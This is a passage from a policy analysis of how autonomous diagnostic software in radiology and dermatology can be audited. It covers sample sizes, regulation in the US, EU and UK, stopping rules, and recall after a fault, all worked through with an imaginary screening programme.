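Without an audit, the readers are the safer choice for anyone who thinks one disaster is worse than the same harm spread over ten years. In about three years out of four, the readers miss between 30 and 70 patients, and they miss more than 100 only about once in a century. A programme could probably recall and treat 50 patients a year, but 500 in one year might overwhelm its clinics. However, the readers distribute the risk less fairly, because in any year it all falls on patients at a few sites.

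An audit needs far fewer re-reads to find a fault in a model shared by all sites than to find one in the readers at each site. If one in 120 of the patients cleared by a faulty reader or model was cleared wrongly, an auditor who never makes mistakes must re-read about 360 cleared cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these errors. To check the model, the auditor can draw those 360 cases from the whole programme, but checking the readers takes 360 from each of the 50 sites, or 18,000 in all.

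If the auditor re-reads 18,000 cases a year in either programme, three in every ten cleared cases get a second reading. A fault then causes about three misses, on average, before the auditor finds one of them. If the programme corrects every fault as soon as the auditor finds it, the readers together miss about 16 patients a year, while the model misses about three patients once every ten years.

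This result depends on the premises about recognition and action. If the auditors cannot see the lesions that the faulty model overlooks, they will report no errors while it misses 500 patients a year. Fifty readers with different habits can check one another, and a patient who moves to another town gets a reader with different weaknesses. A single model does not allow this comparison. Real readers vary less than these fifty, though, because many attended the same courses.

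The model is easier to audit only when its fault affects every site. Suppose a badly adjusted camera at one site causes the model to miss 10 patients there and none elsewhere. A sample of 360 cases pooled across all sites would contain about 7 from that site, and the chance of finding a miss would be about 6 per cent. The auditor would need 360 cases from each site to be confident of finding the fault.

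Auditors need to examine both pooled and local results. Brady and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where software for detecting brain bleeds seems to be getting worse. Records from the hospital's scanners then show that the problem is confined to one scanner and followed an upgrade to that scanner's software. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, supports this kind of comparison by presenting a site's results alongside national ones.

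But the registry depends on the review that autonomous software would remove. In comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025) names the radiologist's final report as the main standard for judging the software. Cases that the software clears alone have no such report. A registry could include autonomous services only if they supplied re-readings or later diagnoses for a sample of the patients they cleared.

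### Which patients each method protects

Case-by-case review can catch a mistake in time to help any patient, but an audit can do this only for patients in its sample. Even with 10,900 re-reads in the imaginary programme, about 41 of the 50 missed patients would get no further check.

Most of an audit's benefit goes to later patients. Suppose it shows that half the misses involve one kind of lesion, and the maker corrects the fault. The software then misses 25 fewer patients in every later year, nearly as many as the reviewers would have caught, and nobody has to read 60,000 images a year. The correction comes too late for the patients whom the software missed in the first year, whose cases revealed the fault, probably without their knowledge.

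A third group is patients waiting for a clinician's time. NICE describes a backlog of 441,000 dermatology appointments in England and 159 vacant full-time posts for consultant dermatologists. It cites an analysis in which autonomous use of DERM roughly halves the number of eligible lesions sent to a dermatologist. Reviewing every discharge might therefore save one patient while delaying another's diagnosis. But NICE is not sure that autonomous use would free much time overall, because many patients might move from the urgent list to the routine one.

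Patients may also want a person involved for reasons that error rates do not capture. In an evaluation that NICE considered, interviewers spoke to 21 people offered a DERM assessment by hospitals. They were highly satisfied, especially with its speed, but some accepted the software only because a professional would check its answer. The lay members of NICE's committee worried that people cleared by software alone might not trust the result and would go back to their GP. If many did, they would use up some of the time the software saved.

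### The positions of radiologists, developers and health services

In June 2020, after a workshop on AI in imaging, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (ACR and RSNA, 2020) wrote to the FDA objecting to autonomous software, including programs that identify normal scans. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that one of their reasons was that no research-based criteria existed for showing that such software would work equally well at different sites. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI*, the societies thought the FDA was unlikely to be able to assure the software's safety without stricter testing and surveillance.

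They were open to some autonomy. According to Radiology Business, they suggested starting with software that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease in scans taken for another reason. A miss there matters less because nobody was relying on the scan to rule that disease out.

Better audits could in principle answer the 2020 objection, which was mainly about missing evidence. The college's current guidance is harder to satisfy. Its council approved the guidance, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, at its 2026 annual meeting (American College of Radiology, *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, 2026). The guidance recommends limiting use of the software to licensed physicians who could do the same work without it. It also advises against sending out or permanently storing the software's results until such a physician has included them in the usual report.

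A hospital that let software report normal X-rays without human review could not follow this advice, however good its audits were. The college presents the document as guidance, not a legal standard, and expects to revise it as the technology changes. In December 2026 it also launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026).

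The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists also asks its members to supervise AI tools closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. The joint statement by Brady and colleagues, to which that college and the American College of Radiology both contributed, is more open to autonomous use. It calls for strict performance standards and continuous testing, but says the methods for continuous monitoring are not yet mature.

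Oxipit, which makes ChestLink, regards audit and supervision as steps towards autonomy. The company told The Verge that ChestLink had made no "clinically relevant" errors in pilots at several sites. That claim means little without the number of cases and a definition of clinical relevance.

Some health services would go further than the radiologists. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reported that the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said it could replace many of its radiologists with AI if the rules allowed. He argued that AI was already better than people at finding breast cancer. Even if he is right, that does not show that AI alone is better than a person and AI together.

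NICE takes a more cautious view, based on comparisons between DERM and dermatologists. In one study, DERM detected 94.0 per cent of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs detected 97.0 per cent. In another, DERM detected 96.0 per cent and dermatologists seeing the patient in person detected 93.8 per cent. The committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. But neither study tested for equivalence, and the confidence interval for DERM in the first study extended down to 84.7 per cent.

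All these groups have a financial interest in the answer. Radiologists earn their living by reading images, makers want to sell software, and hospitals want to spend less on salaries. They disagree partly about how much evidence autonomous use requires, which further audits could help settle. They also disagree about whether a physician should be responsible for every result, which audits could not help settle.

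### Designs between full review and none

Hospitals can require case-by-case review during a trial period and then stop. The American College of Radiology describes a sequence that some institutions complete in three to six months. They run the software on cases with known answers, then try it on a limited number of current patients, and finally release it to all users. In three months the imaginary programme would clear 15,000 patients and miss 12 or 13. Reviewers who catch three in five misses would find 7 or 8 of them. At a service that clears 10,000 patients a year, they would find only 2 or 3 in six months, too few to estimate its miss rate with much precision. A trial also provides little evidence about later versions, so the hospital would need to repeat it after a major update.

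Another compromise is possible in breast screening, where two people normally read each mammogram. Software can replace the second reader, with clinicians settling disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this on past mammograms from 50,000 British women, with 22 readers reviewing the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The result was no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5 per cent. A person still reads every mammogram, so this is not autonomous use, and services that have only one reader cannot adopt it.

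A service can also have clinicians review only the cases about which the software is least certain. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring tenth of the imaginary programme's cleared cases contained 40 of its 50 misses. The table assumes that clinicians find 60 per cent of the misses they read and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the healthy patients:

| Design | Cleared cases read in a year | Missed patients found | Healthy patients sent on |
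|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every cleared case | 60,000 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Random audit only | 10,900 | 5 | 220 |
| Review of the highest-scoring tenth | 6,000 | 24 | 120 |
| Review of the highest-scoring tenth and a random audit of the rest | 16,900 | 25 | 340 |

Reviewing the uncertain cases provides four-fifths of the benefit of full review with a tenth of the reading. Adding the random audit finds only one more patient, but it helps detect confident errors. If a new camera caused 50 more misses a year among low-scoring cases, the audited cases would contain about 12 misses instead of 2.

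On these figures, the combined design is much better than an audit alone and keeps most of the benefit of full review. This advantage depends on the misses having high scores, which each service would have to confirm during its trial period. Clinicians may also judge cases differently when the set has been selected. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that readers may shift their threshold without realising it when a list contains more cancers than usual.

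A service can permanently keep human review for groups on whom there is little evidence, as NICE recommends for people with black or brown skin. Of the two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists, one included nobody with black skin, and in the other, people with black skin made up 1 per cent of participants. The maker's data showed no missed cancers among people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small.

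Review may protect these patients less than it appears to. According to DERM's maker, clinicians are also less accurate at assessing skin lesions in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. A reviewer might therefore overturn a correct result or approve a wrong one. Review is still a reasonable precaution while nobody knows how accurate the software is, and it adds little work when the group is small.

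Better evidence will take a long time to collect. Stakeholders told NICE that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5 per cent of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. If the same share applied to the 1,889 melanomas in the maker's latest figures, at most nine would be in people from these groups. Software that detected all nine could still have a true sensitivity as low as 72 per cent in these groups.

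## Who must audit and what a failed audit triggers

No general rule in American, European or British device law requires anyone to re-read a set number of the cases that diagnostic software clears. Manufacturers in all three places must monitor their products for harm after sale, but they choose most of the method themselves. American law is far more specific about people who read cervical smears, and sets how many negative smears a laboratory must rescreen, how often each reader takes a test, and when a reader has to stop work.

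### Device rules in the United States, the EU and the UK

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA puts these reports in a public database. Reporting does little to catch errors in cases the software cleared, because someone must notice a miss before reporting it. The FDA can order a surveillance study of a particular product and specify the study's sample and reference standard, but its general rules set neither. In September 2025 it requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, but the request created no duties.

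In 2025, the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, also issued voluntary guidance for American hospitals. Under this guidance, a decline in performance counts as a patient safety event, according to Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute. A hospital that follows it could treat a rise in the miss rate as an incident before it has identified an injured patient.

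The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires the manufacturer to have a surveillance plan with threshold values, which it chooses itself, for reassessing the product's risks and benefits. The manufacturer must also report serious incidents within 15 days at most, write regular safety reports and, for Class III products such as DERM, publish a summary of safety and clinical performance.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty to collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's life, again without prescribing a sample. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028.

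Great Britain has had surveillance regulations similar to the EU's since June 2025, and they bind manufacturers. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to audit results against a reference standard "where possible", but this is only guidance. Hospitals' one specific legal duty, in force since October 2024, is to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must give the current version and the year it was installed. The duty doesn't cover software for photographs of eyes and skin, though the college suggests listing that too. The year is also too imprecise for a look-back, the re-examination of past cases after a fault, because an auditor needs to know which patients each version cleared.

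| Rules in late 2026 | Random sample of cleared cases | Reference standard | Minimum sample | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | No general duty | None in general | None in general | Incident reports |
| EU device rules | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides | None | Summary for Class III products |
| British device rules | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides | None | Safety notices |
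| US rules for cervical smears | Yes, plus smears from higher-risk women | Second reading | 10% of negatives | Readers' test results, on request |

### The British commission's proposals

The UK may require more. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists continuous monitoring throughout a product's working life and a public search tool for safety information. It also describes staged authorisation, in which a new model starts under close supervision.

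The commission also wants more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for breaking the law, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* also mentions a power to withdraw approval from products that stop working effectively.

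The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but on enforcement it agreed only that the MHRA should explore additional powers (Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026)). The law has not changed yet. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) expects clearer evidence requirements and a detailed plan by spring 2027. The MHRA's announcement gives no sample size or reference standard, so the evidence requirements will matter more than the promise of continuous monitoring. A manufacturer could monitor processing times and flag rates every day without learning anything about the cases its system misses.

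Two other gaps affect auditors. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* notes that many clinicians do not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which they report problems to the MHRA, covers AI devices. The MHRA also supports letting manufacturers agree certain updates in advance, then install them without a full reassessment. Before deployment, the manufacturer sets out the types of change, their limits and the method of validation in a plan, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. British device regulations do not yet formally provide for these plans, and the MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026. Auditors will need notice of every such update, however minor the manufacturer considers it.

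### Laboratories and readers who fail

In the American proficiency tests described earlier, a laboratory that fails two out of three consecutive tests counts as having participated unsuccessfully. The first time this happens, officials may order training or technical help under the Code of Federal Regulations, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record or it has not tried to correct the problem. They can also suspend or limit its certificate for the tests concerned. A suspension or limit lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must pass two tests in a row before officials will consider reinstatement.

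For cervical smears, the rules apply to each reader, who takes a test every year and needs a score of 90 per cent:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Fails the first test, of 10 slides | Takes another within 45 days |
| Fails the second test, of 10 slides | Receives training, and the laboratory re-examines all cervical smears the reader evaluates from then on, until the reader passes a test of 20 slides |
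| Fails the third test, of 20 slides | Stops reading cervical smears at once, completes at least 35 hours of education and passes another test of 20 slides |

Ten slides, like five specimens, are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well. The test is useful because everyone knows beforehand what failing it will trigger. After the second failure, case-by-case review returns automatically, and the laboratory does not have to convince anyone that the reader is dangerous.

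Regulators in the United States and Europe can force diagnostic software off the market, but someone must first judge that the risk justifies it. No audit score obliges them to act. If software fails a hospital's own audit, the hospital may be free to keep using it while discussing the result with the manufacturer.

The smear rules also require the laboratory to review a patient's negative smears from the previous five years, if it still has them, whenever she is newly found to have cancer or a high-grade lesion. If the laboratory finds an error that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and issue an amended report. A screening programme that uses software could likewise review the earlier cleared images of each newly diagnosed patient. In the imaginary programme, this would mean reviewing at most 950 patients a year among those the software flags, though hindsight would still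 influence the reviewers.

### What would count as local confidence in DERM

NHS England recommends that a hospital new to DERM consider a second clinical read at first and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". This condition concerns how well the hospital runs the software at least as much as how accurate the software is, and NHS England gives no numerical threshold for it. NHS England also promised an independent group to advise on what data hospitals should collect.

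A high rate of agreement between DERM and the second readers would be a poor test. In the studies described earlier, second readers overturned more than a third of DERM's proposed discharges, and most of those patients did not have cancer. A hospital could raise its agreement rate by asking readers to overturn fewer discharges.

Counting confirmed cancers among the lesions DERM would have discharged is a better measure, but it takes a long time. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 200 of these lesions is a cancer. It could second-read 2,370 of them and allow up to six confirmed cancers. If the true rate is one in 500, DERM would pass about 80 per cent of the time. NHS England thinks DERM could discharge around 30 per cent of cases, so a hospital with 8,000 urgent referrals a year would need about a year to collect enough lesions. If it stopped after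 two months, with 400 lesions and no cancers, the true rate could still be as high as one in 133.

Second readers also overlook some cancers. If they find only three in five of the cancers that DERM misses, as the estimate from NICE's assessors implies, the hospital would need to audit about 3,950 lesions for the same assurance.

It would be more practical to measure accuracy on second reads from all the hospitals that use the same version, and to keep the local test for what varies between hospitals. A hospital can find out within weeks whether it has more unreadable photographs than other hospitals, or whether high-risk results reach a dermatologist. If all of 300 such results do, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 fail to. This is a fair reading of confidence in "implementation practices", though it does not prove that the software is safe.

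NHS England wants second reads for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three-year evidence period, but it did not specify what result would justify stopping them. Three years may produce very few cancers in these groups, so the decision on whether to stop should depend on how many occurred.

### Dividing the work

The manufacturer, the hospital and an independent body each have access to different evidence:

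| | Can see | Often cannot see | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Versions, settings and results at all sites | What later happened to patients | Testing updates, comparing sites, warning users |
| Hospital | Original images, equipment and patients' records | Other sites, and changes inside the software | Finding local faults, recalling patients |
| Independent body | Several products run on the same cases | Local changes that nobody reports | Drawing samples, settling disputed cases, publishing results |

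Only the manufacturer or a national body is likely to have enough cases to study small subgroups of patients. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the British commission wants manufacturers to keep monitoring performance in subgroups. But a manufacturer cannot calculate a miss rate from its own logs, so it needs hospitals to send it diagnoses.

The commission wants contracts to set out the duties of the manufacturer and the hospital, so that front-line staff do not carry them all. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, a response from the technology industry, endorses the commission's principle that nobody should be responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. By that principle, a hospital should not be responsible for an update it was never told about. A contract could require the manufacturer to notify the hospital of each update and give it access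 to the previous version, and could guarantee the hospital's right to publish its audit results.

Everyone in the table except the independent body gains when the software passes. The manufacturer keeps its sales and the hospital avoids paying for more readers. Even an outside auditor may be reluctant to fail a product if the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, as manufacturers do with the bodies that certify medical devices in the EU. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each hospital to have a named person who is in charge of monitoring and reports to the clinical director. This makes clear who should act, but the director may also be responsible for the waiting list that the software is meant to shorten.

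A levy on all users could pay for an independent audit without letting anybody choose the auditor. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same version of the software, and each clears 10,000 patients a year at a miss rate of one in 1,200. No single hospital could reliably detect a doubling of misses, but the group could by pooling 10,900 re-reads, 545 from each hospital. If a re-read cost £10, the audit would cost £109,000, about 55p for each cleared patient. Hospitals would still have to pay for local checks, since a pooled sample can hide a fault at one site.

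Money may be the main obstacle. The commission's proposals would place a heavier burden on hospitals to collect and respond to performance data, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. In the MHRA's announcement, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI.

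### Stopping rules fixed in advance

The imaginary programme could adopt a rule from the American smear tests and decide before launch what each result will trigger. Its auditors re-read 250 cleared cases a week and expect 2.7 misses a quarter at the normal miss rate. Six or more misses in a quarter could count as a warning that requires the programme to double its re-reading and look for a cause. At the normal miss rate, chance alone would trigger a warning about once in 18 quarters. If the miss rate had doubled, there would be a 46 per cent chance of a warning in the first quarter.

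The programme could stop autonomous use at the fifteenth miss within 10,900 re-reads. Auditors can apply this rule every week without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the number of misses never goes down, so a sample that reaches 15 early would also have reached 15 by the end. At the doubled rate and the usual pace of re-reading, the fifteenth miss comes after 36 weeks on average. If the rate had risen fivefold, it would come after about 14 weeks.

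Some events should stop the software immediately, whatever the count. One is an unexplained change in the answers to a fixed panel.

### A fault found after 40 weeks

Suppose the miss rate doubles at the start of the year and nothing triggers an early warning. The auditors find the fifteenth miss in week 36, and experts take another four weeks to confirm the disputed cases. By then the software has cleared about 46,000 patients, including 77 whose disease it missed. The auditors have re-read 10,000 cases and found 17 of the misses, while the other 60 patients have letters saying they have no disease.

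The software missed about eight patients in the four weeks of checking alone. A better plan would return cleared cases to human readers as soon as the count reached 15 and let the experts decide afterwards whether the alarm was false.

The audit staff can read only 250 of the 1,154 images that now need a human reader each week, which leaves about 900 for borrowed or overtime readers. If the programme cannot find enough of these readers, it should postpone some routine visits. Switching the software back on to clear the queue would cause more of the kind of misses the programme is trying to stop.

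The programme also reports the fault. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to report adverse incidents to the MHRA independently of the manufacturer, and to use its registry of AI products to find other hospitals with the same software. These hospitals may have the same fault but too few cases to notice it.

Next the auditors look for the cause. They run the software on the fixed panel and get the same results as before, so the software itself probably hasn't changed. Then they sort the 17 misses by clinic, equipment and type of patient. Ten came from a new camera model that took only a fifth of the photographs. For any one feature, chance would produce a cluster this large in about one in 2,000 audits. Even if the auditors had compared 50 features, the chance of finding one would be about one in 40.

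Once the cause is known, the programme can return most images to the software and keep human readers for the new camera, which accounts for about 231 cleared cases a week. Reading those cases would take nearly all of the audit staff's time, so the programme still needs extra readers to continue the audit.

### Look-back and recall

The programme has to decide how many old images to re-read. The table assumes readers who find 90 per cent of the misses and wrongly flag 2 per cent of healthy patients:

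| Unaudited cleared cases | Images to re-read | Missed patients among them | Found | Healthy patients recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the new camera | 7,200 | 36 | 33 | 144 |
| From all cameras | 36,200 | 60 | 54 | 720 |

At 1,000 images a week, the first option takes about seven weeks and the second about 36. Re-reading the other 29,000 images would find 21 more patients if the software missed cases at the rate the programme accepted when it adopted it. The programme could reasonably limit the look-back to the new camera, since the 8,000 re-reads from other cameras found only the seven misses expected. But if it has not found a convincing cause, it has no good reason to leave any group out.

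Patients could trust a wrong result for seven weeks, so the programme should write at once to everyone the software cleared using a photograph from a new camera, tell them that a check is under way and ask them to report symptoms. Patients whose image is missing or unreadable need a new photograph. Patients the readers flag need an examination, and their doctors need a corrected report.

All this depends on records of which camera and software version produced each result. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. If the programme kept its logs for only six months, by the end of the 40 weeks it would have lost those from the first 14.

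### Conditions for restarting

If the manufacturer supplies a separate threshold for the new camera, the repaired software should detect the cases that the look-back found it had missed. Passing that test proves little, because the manufacturer probably used those cases to choose the threshold. The programme also needs to test the software on new cases.

The programme can test the repaired software without extra reading. While clinicians read all the new camera's images, the software runs in shadow mode, and auditors count the patients with disease whom it would have cleared. The fault had raised the miss rate for this camera to one in 200. If the software misses no more than one patient in 950 cases it would have cleared, the programme can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is now below one in 200. Software that had returned to its normal miss rate would pass 81 per cent of the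 time. The test would take about four weeks.

Neither the manufacturer nor the manager whose budget pays for the human readers should decide whether the software has passed. An independent clinician can apply the rule, provided the programme wrote it down before the results came in. Software that has been only partly repaired could still pass. If the new threshold had only halved the camera's miss rate, to one in 400, the software would pass 31 per cent of the time. The auditors should therefore re-read extra images from that camera for several months after the restart.
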